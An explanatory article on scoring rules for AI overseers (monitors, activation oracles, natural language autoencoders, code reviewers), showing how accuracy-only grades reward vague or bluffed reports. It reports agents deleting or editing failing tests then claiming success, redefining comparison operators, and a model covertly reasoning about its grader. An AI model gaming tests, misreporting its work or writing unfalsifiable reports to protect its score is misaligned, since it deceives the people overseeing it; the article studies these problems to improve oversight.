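# Scoring rules that reward AI overseers for falsifiable rather than hedged claims

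## What AI overseers report, and what makes a claim checkable

An AI overseer is an AI system that reports on another AI system or on that system's work. Developers need overseers because AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by running commands and editing files, now produce far more than people can read. A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a number to an overseer's report, given the facts as they later turn out. Developers use these scores to compare overseers and to train them, and training makes high-scoring reports more common. If the formula penalises false statements but not empty ones, an overseer can protect its score by writing things that no fact could contradict. Researchers study how often that happens and which formulas would reward specific, checkable statements instead.

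According to monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally, and are often built from a developer's own internal models. Steinhardt (2026), in the talk *Oversight Foundation Models*, describes a more ambitious goal of training AI assistants to understand other models and "report back to us in terms we can act on". *Foundation Models for Oversight*, from Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems, lists questions people would want to ask such an assistant, including whether a model has an objective it would not admit to and in which important situations it underperforms on purpose. A yes or no might settle the first question, but the second needs an answer in prose, which leaves much more room to be vague.

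### Monitors, explainers and reviewers

A monitor reads a record of what an AI system did and reports possible misconduct. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) ran one over 8,600 real sessions in which coding agents worked for human users. The monitor was a language model with a written rubric that defined the misbehaviour, gave a procedure for deciding whether it was present, and included worked examples. For each session, the model answered yes or no to whether the misbehaviour was present, and marked whether the decision was a "tough call" and whether any misbehaviour was severe. In the public part of the data, it found severe overselling of success in 1.8% of sessions and severe weakening of oversight in 1.9%. In one session, a user asked for updated integration tests, and the agent deleted a failing test that it could not convert, then announced that the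 conversion was complete. Large developers layer several such systems. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a stack that starts with probes on the model's internal activity, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response.

An explainer describes in words why a model behaved as it did or what its activations represent. Activations are the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. One current explainer is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a pair of models in which one describes an activation in words and the other tries to rebuild the activation from those words alone. Researchers use NLAs to audit models before release. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a case from the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. NLA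 descriptions suggested that the model was reasoning about a grader, although the prompt hadn't mentioned grading and the model's output didn't acknowledge it. NLA descriptions also contain a good deal of confabulation, which is invented detail stated as if the explainer had observed it.

A reviewer names the faults in a piece of work, such as code, an answer or a paper. *How the Claude Code team does code review*, a post by Wang et al. (2026), describes how the team behind Anthropic's coding agent handles proposed changes to its software. Several agents look for bugs in parallel, verifiers vote on each finding, and the system ranks the surviving findings by severity. An unresolved finding blocks the change. From June to September 2026, the number of accepted changes more than doubled, while the share that the team later had to undo fell by more than 40%. It is hard to tell how much of that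 fall is due to the AI reviewer, since it is one of six layers of checks.

### How developers grade and train overseers

Grades for monitors are mostly counts of alarms. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) tests whether monitors notice reward hacks, tricks by which an agent earns a passing score without doing the task. It sets each monitor's threshold so that the monitor wrongly flags 2% of ordinary passes, then measures the share of hacks caught. With the agent's written reasoning hidden, the monitor Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 86% of one model's hacks on a set of programming tasks and 61% of the hacks by a group of other models. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) separately counts false alarms on honest failures, sessions in which the agent tried and did not succeed. Its main criterion allows alarms on at most 20% of these sessions. Grades like these depend on whether the monitor raised an alarm,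 and its wording has no effect on them.

Wording matters a great deal when developers train on the text itself. In reinforcement learning, a program or a person scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. Bazzani and Mossing trained the describing half of their NLA this way for 500 rounds, with eight attempts at each activation. An attempt scored well if the other model could rebuild the activation closely from it. They then added a second reward from a language model judge, which rewarded verifiably true claims in the description and penalised verifiably false ones. They kept that phase short because long training under the judge had made the descriptions "vague and hedgy". The activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains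 that its training questions have known answers, such as what a hidden instruction contained or which words came next in the text. Developers can give reviewers a similar signal by training them on votes like those on the Claude Code team.

### What a claim rules out

A claim is falsifiable if someone can say in advance what observation would show it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper*, the philosopher of science developed this idea from a contrast he noticed as a young man in Vienna. Einstein's theory of relativity implied that light bends towards massive bodies, which was very improbable under the physics of the day and which Arthur Eddington's observations of 1919 could have contradicted. Popper thought the psychoanalytic theories of Freud and Adler could be made to fit any human behaviour, which their followers saw as a strength. He held that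 a theory compatible with every possible observation predicts nothing, and that anyone who counts observations in a theory's favour must have "laid down beforehand" which ones would count against it.

From this, Popper concluded that a claim's content is what it rules out. The law of conservation of energy, for example, amounts to the statement that there is no perpetual motion machine. The more a claim rules out, the more ways there are to test it, and the less probable it is before testing. Popper valued improbable theories that nevertheless come close to the truth, not claims that are merely likely to be wrong. An explainer that invents a precise detail therefore gains nothing by it, even though the detail adds content.

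Overseers can use a claim's base rate as a practical stand-in for its content. The base rate is how often the claim would be true of a case picked at random from a reference set. In Zhang's public sessions, "The agent severely oversold its success" has a base rate of about 1.8%, so a monitor that correctly makes this claim about one session gives its reader a lot of information. "The agent could have communicated more clearly" is probably true of nearly all the sessions, so it is much less informative. The base rate also depends on the reference set. Severe overselling would presumably be far more common among sessions that another monitor had already flagged, so the same claim would be less informative there.

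Popper wrote mainly about universal laws, while a monitor's claims concern a single session. They resemble what he called basic statements, which have the form "There is an X at Y" and can contradict a law. Giving the location makes a claim easier to check. A sceptic can check a report of a suspicious edit in a named file by opening that file, but if the report says only that there is one somewhere, the sceptic has to read the whole session before calling it false, and may still have missed something. Popper also accepted that testing must stop at a statement people agree to accept, and he compared this to a jury's verdict, which a court can later overturn. For overseers, the jury's role belongs to the grader, which is the person, program or model that scores the report and can also be wrong.

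### Hedges that a grader can score

A hedge is wording that lowers the speaker's commitment, such as "probably", "might" or "70% likely". A vague claim has so little specific content that it fits almost any case. Hedging and vagueness can each occur alone, though people tend to confuse them because they often appear in the same sentence. "Something about this session is definitely worth a look" is vague even though it contains no hedge. A hedged claim can also be specific, as in "There is a 70% chance that the agent edited line 12".

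A grader can score "70% likely that X", where X is a definite event, by checking whether X happened and comparing the outcome with the stated probability. "There may be concerns" includes neither an event to check nor a probability to compare. A claim that uses a word like "probably" falls between the two. If the event is definite, the grader can decide in advance to treat "probably" as, say, 75%, although the overseer may have meant 60%.

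Claims given a 70% probability have to be checked in batches, because three in ten of them should turn out false. A monitor is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that claims given 70% come true 70% of the time. If a well-calibrated monitor makes 100 such claims about unrelated sessions, the number that come true will have a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3), or about 4.6, so any count from 61 to 79 is unremarkable. If only 40 come true, the monitor has been overstating its confidence.

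Calibration alone doesn't make a monitor useful. A monitor that gave every one of Zhang's public sessions a 1.8% chance of severe overselling would be almost perfectly calibrated on those sessions, but it wouldn't help find any of the cases. It lacks sharpness, which is how far stated probabilities move from the base rate towards 0 or 1. A proper scoring rule, under which an overseer gets its best expected score by stating its honest probability, takes account of both calibration and sharpness.

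Hedging can be appropriate, because how confident a monitor should be depends on what it has seen. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, the same monitors judge the same sessions under different views. One view includes only the task and the agent's final report, while another adds the complete log of actions and results. A monitor that has only the agent's own account of its success should usually be less confident than one that has the full log. If it is 70% confident but writes a flat accusation, it leaves out the uncertainty that someone needs to know about when deciding whether to stop the agent or spend an hour checking.

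### Four reports on one edited test

Suppose a program has a function that adds up the prices in an order, and a test file, `test_total.py`, which checks that prices of 40 and 60 give a total of 100. Because of a bug, the function returns 90 and the test fails. A developer tells a coding agent to fix the failing test, clearly meaning that it should repair the function. The agent opens the test file and changes the expected value from 100 to 90. The test now passes, but customers still get the wrong total.

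Agents do behave this way. ImpossibleBench is a benchmark whose makers altered the tests so that they contradict the written specification, which leaves no legitimate way to pass. The right response, as *EPISTEME* (2026) points out, is to report the faulty test. Frontier models often pass anyway, and *Truthgate* (2026) lists modifying the tests among their methods. A monitor that reads the session with the edited total could write any of these reports:

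- (A) "Some actions may warrant attention."
- (B) "The agent might have tampered with tests."
- (C) "70%: the agent changed the expected value in `test_total.py` so that it passes."
- (D) "The agent changed the expected value in `test_total.py` so that it passes."

Nothing would refute "some actions may warrant attention", because the word "may" keeps the claim from being false even if the session turns out to be spotless. Any reasonably long session contains an action that somebody might want to look at, so the base rate of the claim is close to 100%. Report A is also true of the session with the edited test, so a grader that checks only for errors will find none in the report.

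Report B, "The agent might have tampered with tests," is better because it names a type of misconduct and gives the reader some idea of where to look. But it reports only a possibility, so it would not be wrong even if the test files turned out to be untouched. "Tampered" is also vague. *EPISTEME* distinguishes an agent that edits the test file from one that leaves the file alone and tailors its code to the faulty test, for example by returning the expected value for that one input. *Truthgate* mentions agents that redefine the comparison operator so that an equality check succeeds when it should not. If the grader decides which of these count as tampering only after reading the session, the grader can make report B right or wrong at will. A checkable version would be "The agent changed at least one line in a test file," which anyone can disprove by comparing the files before and after and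 finding no difference.

Report C describes an event that a grader can check quickly. The grader compares the two versions of `test_total.py`, then runs both against the agent's code. The event did not happen if the expected value is the same in both versions, or if it changed but the old version would have passed too. The phrase "so that it passes" has to be read as describing the effect of the change, because the agent's motive would be much harder to establish. If the event did not happen, the 70% claim lowers the monitor's score, though by less than a 95% claim would have, and counts as one miss in the monitor's record of 70% claims.

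Report D, the flat version, is the easiest to refute, because checking a single case can show whether it is true or false. Popper's test alone would seem to favour it, but whether it is the better report depends on the evidence. If the monitor found the edit in the log, it should write D, since a figure of 70% would understate its evidence. If it inferred the edit from a suspiciously positive summary, D claims more than the evidence supports. Even very weak evidence gives the monitor no reason to fall back on "some actions may warrant attention", because it can assign the same definite event a probability of 5%, which a grader can also score. The monitor may still be pushed towards the vaguer wording because report C can be wrong in more ways. If the agent edited a different file or deleted the test outright, C would be false, but A and B would not be refuted.

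## Why grading for accuracy can make vague reports win

Suppose the monitor that read the session with the edited test is 70% confident that the agent changed the expected value. It could report the change with 70% confidence (C), report it as certain (D), or write only "Some actions may warrant attention" (A). The best-scoring report depends on how the grader calculates the score, and A scores best under several methods that seem natural.

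### The arithmetic of three grades

The simplest grade is the share of claims that are correct. A generous grader will mark A correct in, say, 98% of sessions. C and D will be correct 70% of the time. A grader that only counts right and wrong ignores the figure in C, so the monitor gains nothing by stating it.

A grader might instead punish errors, giving +1 for a true claim, −2 for a false one and 0 for one it can't check. C's expected score is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = +0.1. If the grader still marks A as true, A's expected score is 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 2 = +0.94. A stricter grader would call A uncheckable and give it 0, which puts C ahead by 0.1. But if the monitor is only 60% confident in C, C's expected score falls to −0.2, and the monitor does better by reporting an uncheckable claim like A.

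Tests of AI models often use another grading rule, which gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for an error or silence. Suppose the monitor gives D, the flat accusation about the edit, only a 10% chance of being true. Making that accusation earns 0.1 points on average and silence earns 0, so under this rule the monitor should accuse the agent, even though nine in ten such accusations would be false.

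| Grade | A, marked true 98% of the time | C or D at 70% confidence | D at 10% confidence | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of claims correct | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 | not counted |
| +1 true, −2 false, 0 uncheckable | +0.94 | +0.10 | −1.70 | 0 |
| 1 correct, 0 for error or silence | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 |

A heavier penalty for false claims makes this problem worse. Suppose a true claim earns *a* points and a false one loses *b*. A claim with probability *p* of being true then has an expected score of *ap* − *b*(1 − *p*), which equals (*a* + *b*)*p* − *b*. This score depends on no feature of the claim except its probability. A vaguer claim with a higher probability *q* therefore has an expected score that is higher by (*a* + *b*)(*q* − *p*), and this difference grows with the penalty. In the example it is 3 × 0.28 = 0.84, the difference between 0.94 and 0.10.

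Reports become vague when the grade penalizes errors but not empty truths or uncheckable claims. This may have happened with Bazzani and Mossing's NLA descriptions. An overseer bluffs when the grader requires a definite answer and silence scores no better than an error. Training on the grade is enough to produce either outcome, even if the overseer never works out these incentives.

### Penalties that depend on a confidence target

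In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the bluffing in language models to grading that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. They asked one model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. They compare this to a student in an exam who loses nothing by guessing. They prove that guessing is the best strategy under this grading. Abstaining always scores 0, but as long as some possible answer is correct, the model must give at least one answer a probability above zero, and that answer has an expected score above 0. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, might still score that response below a fair answer with factual errors.

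The effect on rankings can be large. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), a version of the work published in *Nature*, compared two OpenAI models from 2025 on 4,326 factual questions. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. If each error subtracted one point, GPT-5-mini would have scored −0.05 per question and o4-mini −0.56. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from declining to answer, not from knowing less.

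The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to state a confidence target *t* in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake costs *t*/(1 − *t*). A model with probability *p* of being right then has an expected score of

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. For a target of 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 paper misprints it as 2, which would put the break-even point at two thirds.) A monitor that is 80% sure of its accusation expects 0.8 − 0.6 = +0.2 and should make it. At 70% it expects 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and should keep quiet, and the 10% guess that paid off under the 1-or-0 grade now expects −2.6. Researchers also write the rule on other scales. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − *t* for a correct answer and −*t* for a wrong one, which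 is the same rule multiplied by 1 − *t* and leads to the same decisions.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether four frontier models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, act on a stated target. The models declined more often as the target rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all of them scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Smaller models seem to respond more to the wording of the prompt than to the target. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the target at 0.75, adding a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Training on the rule may work better than stating it, though *Reinforcement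 Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to train one model on randomly sampled targets failed, apparently because the varying penalties made the optimisation too noisy.

### Choosing an easy claim

An overseer that follows its confidence target perfectly can still fill its reports with easy claims, because the target only determines whether it should answer. The birthday question fixed how specific an answer had to be by asking for a day and a month. If the grader had accepted ranges, a model that knew nothing about Kalai could have said "between 1 January and 30 November". That answer has a probability of about 334/365, or 0.915, of being correct, so with a target of 0.75 its expected score is (0.915 − 0.75)/0.25 = 0.66 points, compared with 0 for admitting ignorance.

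A monitor usually has this freedom, since it decides what to report as well as whether to report. Suppose the target is 0.75 and the grader marks "Some actions may warrant attention" true 98% of the time. That report has an expected score of 0.92 points. If the monitor is 95% sure the agent changed the expected value, reporting that has an expected score of only 0.80. Raising the target to 0.9 widens the gap, with expected scores of 0.80 for the vague report and 0.50 for the specific one.

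Kalai and colleagues say that a model should give "the most useful response in which it is at least t confident", but their score has no term for usefulness, so it doesn't reward the model for choosing that response over a safer one. They mention hedging and omitting details as other ways to signal uncertainty, but don't analyze either. That is reasonable for short factual questions, where the question mostly determines what the answer must contain.

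A grader can get that advantage by asking a monitor fixed questions, such as "Did the agent change an expected value in a test file?", but the monitor will then report only the kinds of misconduct that somebody thought to ask about. The grader could also treat A as silence and give it 0. This removes the emptiest reports but still allows claims that are checkable but too easy, such as "The agent changed at least one line in a test file." If the monitor gives that claim an 85% chance, it expects 0.4 points at a target of 0.75, while the more informative claim about the expected value, at 70%, expects −0.2. Testing whether claims are checkable won't change that order, because both are. The score also has to depend on how informative a claim is, as rewards that give more points for specific claims try to do.

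### How people choose between precise and safe answers

People make the same choice when they answer from memory or estimate a quantity, and they don't simply pick the safest answer. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Yaniv and Foster (1995) ran three studies in which participants ranked estimates by preference. The rankings fitted a model that adds a value for accuracy to one for informativeness, so a precise estimate could rank above a vaguer one that was more accurate. One of their examples is a forecast that inflation will be between 0% and 80%, which is almost certain to be correct but too vague to be useful.

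In *Strategic Regulation of Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) looked at the people who give the answers. In earlier experiments by Koriat and Goldsmith, participants could withhold answers and, for example, earned 25 cents for each correct answer and lost 25 cents for each wrong one. They were more accurate than people who had to answer everything, but gave fewer correct answers. When the penalty was ten times the bonus, they withheld more. In Kalai's terms, this raised the target from 0.5 to about 0.91, and participants adjusted to it, unlike Moon's small models.

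A grader can easily notice when an overseer withholds claims, but may not notice when its wording becomes coarser. Goldsmith and colleagues describe a study by Ronald Fisher in which people recalled a filmed robbery. After 40 days they volunteered as many statements as they had soon after seeing it, and about 90% were correct both times. But two independent judges rated the statements for detail and found the later ones coarser. A grader that only counted statements and checked their accuracy would have missed this loss, and it would miss the same change in an overseer's reports.

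Goldsmith and colleagues asked people general-knowledge questions about quantities and had them answer each with a narrow interval and then a wide one. For example, participants gave a 3-year interval and then a 10-year interval for when Boris Becker last won the Wimbledon men's final. For each question, they later chose which answer they would give as an expert witness before a government committee. Across three experiments, they chose the narrow answer for about 55% of the questions. In the last experiment, correct narrow answers paid more than correct wide ones, and participants chose narrow answers more often when the difference was larger. About 90% of choices fitted a simple rule of giving the narrow answer if confidence in it passed some minimum and the wide answer otherwise. A model in which people compare the expected value of both answers accounted for 76%.

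The rule breaks down for people who know very little. Someone who has no idea when Disney's *Snow White* came out would need to say something like "between 1880 and 1970" to be 80% sure of being right. In *Control Over Grain Size in Memory Reporting*, Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let participants make their answers as wide as they liked. Participants who knew too little often gave a narrower answer that they didn't much believe, or said "don't know" if the experiment allowed it. Ackerman and Goldsmith concluded that people also have a minimum level of informativeness, below which an answer isn't worth giving. The same reluctance may explain a result from Yaniv and Foster (1997), who told people to make their intervals wide enough for 95% of them to contain the true value. Only 47% of the intervals did, and they would have had to be 17 times as wide to reach 95%. Overconfidence could account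 for some of this gap, but it would have to be enormous to account for all of it.

This minimum seems to come from the norms of conversation, since a person who gives a uselessly wide answer risks ridicule. A grade that counts only errors does not penalize such answers. An overseer may have learned some of the norm from human text, but training on the grade would tend to weaken it.

### What a guess is worth

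If people only tried to be right, they would make the emptiest guesses available. *Guessing as Compression* gives the example "Some country will win the world cup", which would count as an excellent guess. Dorst and Mandelkern (2021), in *Good Guesses*, propose a formula for what people do instead. They start from a question with a fixed list of complete answers, and value a guess *g* at

*P*(*g*) × *J*^*Q*(*g*),

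where *P*(*g*) is the probability that the guess is true and *Q*(*g*) is the share of complete answers that it rules out. The number *J*, which is at least 1, is how much the guesser cares about being informative. A false guess is worth nothing, however precise it is.

Their main example is a student, Latif, choosing among four law schools. Past choices suggest a 38% chance of Yale, 30% of Harvard, 20% of Stanford and 12% of NYU. "Yale" rules out three of the four answers, so with *J* = 5 it is worth 0.38 × 5^0.75, or about 1.27. "Yale or Harvard" rules out two and is worth 0.68 × 5^0.5, or about 1.52, so it is the best guess at this *J*. Below *J* = 1.67 the best guess is that Latif will go to one of the four, and above 10.25 it is "Yale". The formula also explains why "not Yale" sounds odd as a guess even though it is 62% likely. "Not Yale" is never the best choice because "not NYU" also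 rules out one school and is 88% likely.

Grading for accuracy corresponds to *J* = 1, where *J*^*Q*(*g*) is always 1 and only the probability counts. Suppose the monitor is considering four explanations for the passing test. The agent changed the expected value (70%), deleted the test (15%), altered some other file (10%) or repaired the function (5%). At *J* = 1, the best report is that one of these things happened. When *J* is above about 2.2, the best report is that the agent changed the expected value, even though the monitor's confidence in that explanation hasn't changed.

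If the formula were used as a grade, someone would have to list the possible answers, and that list affects the scores. The question "Will Latif go to Yale?" has only two answers, which are equally informative, so "no" becomes the best guess. A grader who splits "altered some other file" into ten separate files changes every report's score. *Better permissible guesses* (Linnemann and Azhar, 2024) offers a simpler account of guessing that doesn't use expected values in this way, though it rests on the same trade-off. How the two goals are combined also matters. Dorst and Mandelkern criticise an older rule by the philosopher Isaac Levi, which subtracts a penalty for every answer left open, whether or not the guess is true. A contradiction leaves no answers open, so it scores 0 and can beat a sensible guess with a negative expected score. A grader that added a bonus for specificity could make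 a similar mistake and reward an explainer for inventing detail.

Dorst and Mandelkern think that giving up some accuracy for information is usually rational. In a joint post, they apply this to experiments in which people give intervals they are supposed to be 90% sure of. Typically only 40% to 60% of the intervals contain the true value, and psychologists usually blame overconfidence. But when researchers asked people how many of their ten intervals were right, the average answer was about six. People evidently weren't 90% sure of their intervals, which suggests that they were making informative guesses. Dorst adds that a dinner guest who promised to arrive "between 5 and 8" would be giving a safe estimate but not an informative one.

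One commenter objected that this shows only that informative guesses are useful in ordinary life, and that narrow intervals would still be a mistake if participants understood what a 90% interval was and were paid for calibration. Dorst partly agreed, but pointed out that most of these experiments don't pay people in a way that makes honest intervals the best strategy, and that such a payment is hard to design. Paying for intervals that contain the truth encourages people to widen them. Paying for narrow intervals requires deciding how much to pay for narrowness. If the reward is highest when nine intervals in ten are right, people can give nine that run from zero to infinity and one that is obviously wrong. A monitor graded on whether 90% of its claims hold up could likewise submit nine reports like A and one accusation it is sure is false.

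## Vagueness in systems that explain a model's internal activity

The most direct evidence about vague overseers comes from explainers that read activations, because researchers can often compare an explainer's claims with the text the model was processing. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sentence stating that Carl Reiner hosted the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards on 9 March 2002. An explainer might output only "an award ceremony was held", which is true but fits many sentences, or it might give the wrong host or date. Attempts to reduce either problem have often made the other worse.

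### How an activation oracle learns to answer

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) build the oracle from a copy of the model they want to study. They run the original model on some text and record its activations at one layer. They then give the oracle a prompt containing the layer number, one placeholder symbol for each recorded activation, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, they rescale each recorded activation to the length of the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder and add it to that activation. The oracle then writes its answer.

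The oracle's training set has about a million questions with reference answers. Most ask for the words just before or after the recorded activations, and the rest ask about hidden instructions or are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven existing datasets. Training raises the probability the oracle gives to each successive word of the reference answer, so the oracle learns to write answers like those in its training data. It gets no separate reward for being specific.

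Some of those reference answers are partly vague. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reproduces a training question about how an assistant engages its user. According to the reference answer, the assistant presents logical paradoxes involving quantum mechanics, "sparking curiosity and deeper inquiry". A reader could check the part about paradoxes, but the quoted phrase would suit almost any lively conversation. Training pushes the oracle to produce both. Even if the activations don't contain the answer, the oracle can learn what answers to such questions usually look like.

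Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles mainly on secrets with a definite answer. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word without ever saying it, and the oracle has to name the word. The oracle succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looked inside the model. A vague answer counts as wrong in a test like this, so the result is weak evidence of how an oracle handles open questions.

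### Vague answers and invented ones

Jakkli and colleagues (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, put more open-ended questions to the publicly released oracles for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba. They found many of the answers "vague to the point of being unfalsifiable". In one experiment, they questioned the oracle at 77 points across 33 solutions that a Qwen3 model had written to problems in geometry, physics, logic and similar fields. A Claude Opus judge classed 38 of the 77 answers (49.4%) as vague or generic. With so few answers, the underlying rate could easily be 40% or 60%.

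When the researchers pressed the oracle to be specific, it often made up an answer. They gave the Qwen3 model arithmetic problems and asked the oracle to predict the result before the model had written any of it. The oracle repeatedly predicted 10 and 12, whether the correct answer was 138 or −8,369. These predictions are falsifiable but contain no information about the problem. When asked why a model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, the oracle gave an answer that was both correct and specific about 10% of the time. That fell to about 5% after the researchers removed cases that a language model could work out from the preceding text alone.

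Jakkli and colleagues call this last problem text inversion. Because an oracle is trained mostly to produce nearby words, it can recover them from the activations and paraphrase them. The resulting answer may be specific and true but add nothing to what the transcript already shows.

Zhao and colleagues measured how much direct questions lead explainers to invent answers. They used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each giving a name, age, sex, main complaint and one clinical finding, and recorded a model's activations at the end of each sentence. When asked for the patient's name, an activation oracle gave a wrong name 99% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. Two other explainers trained on questions gave wrong names 87% and 90% of the time. The researchers' own method first tries to reconstruct the original sentence, and a separate model then answers questions using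 only that text. This method gave a wrong name 10% of the time and the right name 3% of the time, and otherwise left the name out.

Their training includes a reward for getting names and numbers right, but that can't explain this difference, because the rate of wrong names was already 6% before they applied the reward. A more likely reason is that the explainer no longer had to answer a question about a name it couldn't recover. Omitting the name makes the description less specific, but that is appropriate here because the method could almost never supply the right one.

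### Changing the training questions

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) traces much of the vagueness to LatentQA, the set of questions about hidden instructions in the original training data. These questions often ask for a particular fact about a complicated prompt, and the researchers think that fact is often hard to retrieve from the activations. When it is hard to retrieve, the oracle learns to guess or to stay general. The questions are also about what a user's prompt contained, whereas people mostly want to ask an oracle about the model's reasoning.

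To write new questions, they gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a chain of reasoning produced by the model under study. Sonnet cut the reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the activations. Replacing LatentQA with these questions, and changing nothing else, raised the oracle's average score on a set of 11 tests from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance. This was the largest gain from any single change. The full recipe scored 0.435. It also gave the oracle activations from five layers instead of one, took more training text from the model's own output and added the activations at greater strength.

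One of the 11 tests measures vagueness. A model judges whether the oracle's answer is concrete, specific to the problem and falsifiable, and a higher score means less vagueness. The full recipe raised this score from 0.076 to 0.205, but many answers were still vague. The hallucination score, where higher means fewer invented claims, first fell with the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle making more specific claims, which gave the judge more to catch. The remaining changes then raised the score from 68.8% to 84.6%.

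The initial drop suggests that the original oracle's vague answers had hidden some gaps in its knowledge. The later rise shows that an oracle can sometimes become more specific without losing accuracy. Hallucinations also fell roughly in proportion to the number of text positions from which the oracle received activations, so giving an explainer activations from more positions can reduce both vagueness and hallucination.

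Rewarding specificity directly worked less well. Bauer and colleagues tried reinforcement learning with a model judge whose criteria included whether an answer was "specific and falsifiable". Some test scores improved and others got worse, and they weren't confident that the resulting oracle was more useful. They think the main obstacle was the judge, which couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones.

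They had more success with a method that needs no further training. They asked the oracle the same question ten times and kept its answer only if at least eight of the ten samples agreed. On the secret-word task, the unfiltered oracle was right 46.6% of the time. The filter kept its answers to 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were correct.

Out of 1,000 such questions, the unfiltered oracle would get 466 right and 534 wrong. With the filter it would answer 194, getting 183 right and 11 wrong. The filter gives up 283 correct answers to avoid 523 errors, which is worthwhile if the penalty for an error is more than about 0.54 (283/523) of the reward for a correct answer. In Kalai and colleagues' terms, this is a confidence target of about 0.35. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) also found that agreement among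 samples gave the best-calibrated confidence for free-text answers, while asking the oracle to state its confidence as a number was useless.

Both results come from tasks with single-word answers. Agreement might be a poor filter for longer answers, because vague claims are easier to agree on. For example, ten samples are more likely to agree that a model is checking its work than on which step it is checking.

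### What an NLA's reward pays for

An NLA has no reference answers during its main training, so its descriptions don't simply copy the vagueness of a question set. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model under study. One becomes the verbalizer, which describes activations in text, and the other becomes the reconstructor, which rebuilds activations from those descriptions. Because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, they first give both models a supervised warm start. Claude Opus 4.5 reads a snippet of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most likely use to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write this list from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list. The researchers ask Claude to be precise, but they also recommend words like "often" and "typically"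 where the model would be uncertain. Some of the hedging in NLA descriptions may therefore come from the warm start.

Reinforcement learning follows. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation *h*. For each description *z*, the reconstructor produces an estimate *ĥ*(*z*), and the description's reward is

−‖*h* − *ĥ*(*z*)‖²,

so a closer estimate earns more. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the same descriptions to improve its estimates. A further penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its starting point, which helps to keep the text readable.

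Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. This fraction is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average activation. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the NLAs in their study finished at 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward already discourages completely empty descriptions. If the verbalizer wrote "This is a piece of text" every time, the reconstructor could do no better than guess the average activation, and the fraction of variance explained would be 0. The accuracy grades in the previous section did the opposite, giving the highest score to "Some actions may warrant attention". However, the reward doesn't penalize a false claim if the reconstructor does equally well with it.

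The reward also doesn't distinguish between information that people want and information that only helps to rebuild the activation. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B, the model they studied, to answer mathematics problems without writing out any steps, then checked whether the NLA's description mentioned a plausible method for solving them. Scores on this test improved over the first 100 rounds of training and then declined, even as reconstruction kept improving. Descriptions could be at most 150 tokens long, and Bazzani and Mossing suggest that details useful for reconstruction may have crowded out details useful to an auditor.

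### Informative descriptions with false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the checkable claims from an NLA's descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the source text. About 64% of the claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of the claims that named an entity and 24% of those about finer details. The false claims were usually related to the text. For example, the NLA produced a claim that a passage about Korean historical records mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which is a real source of that kind but doesn't appear in the passage.

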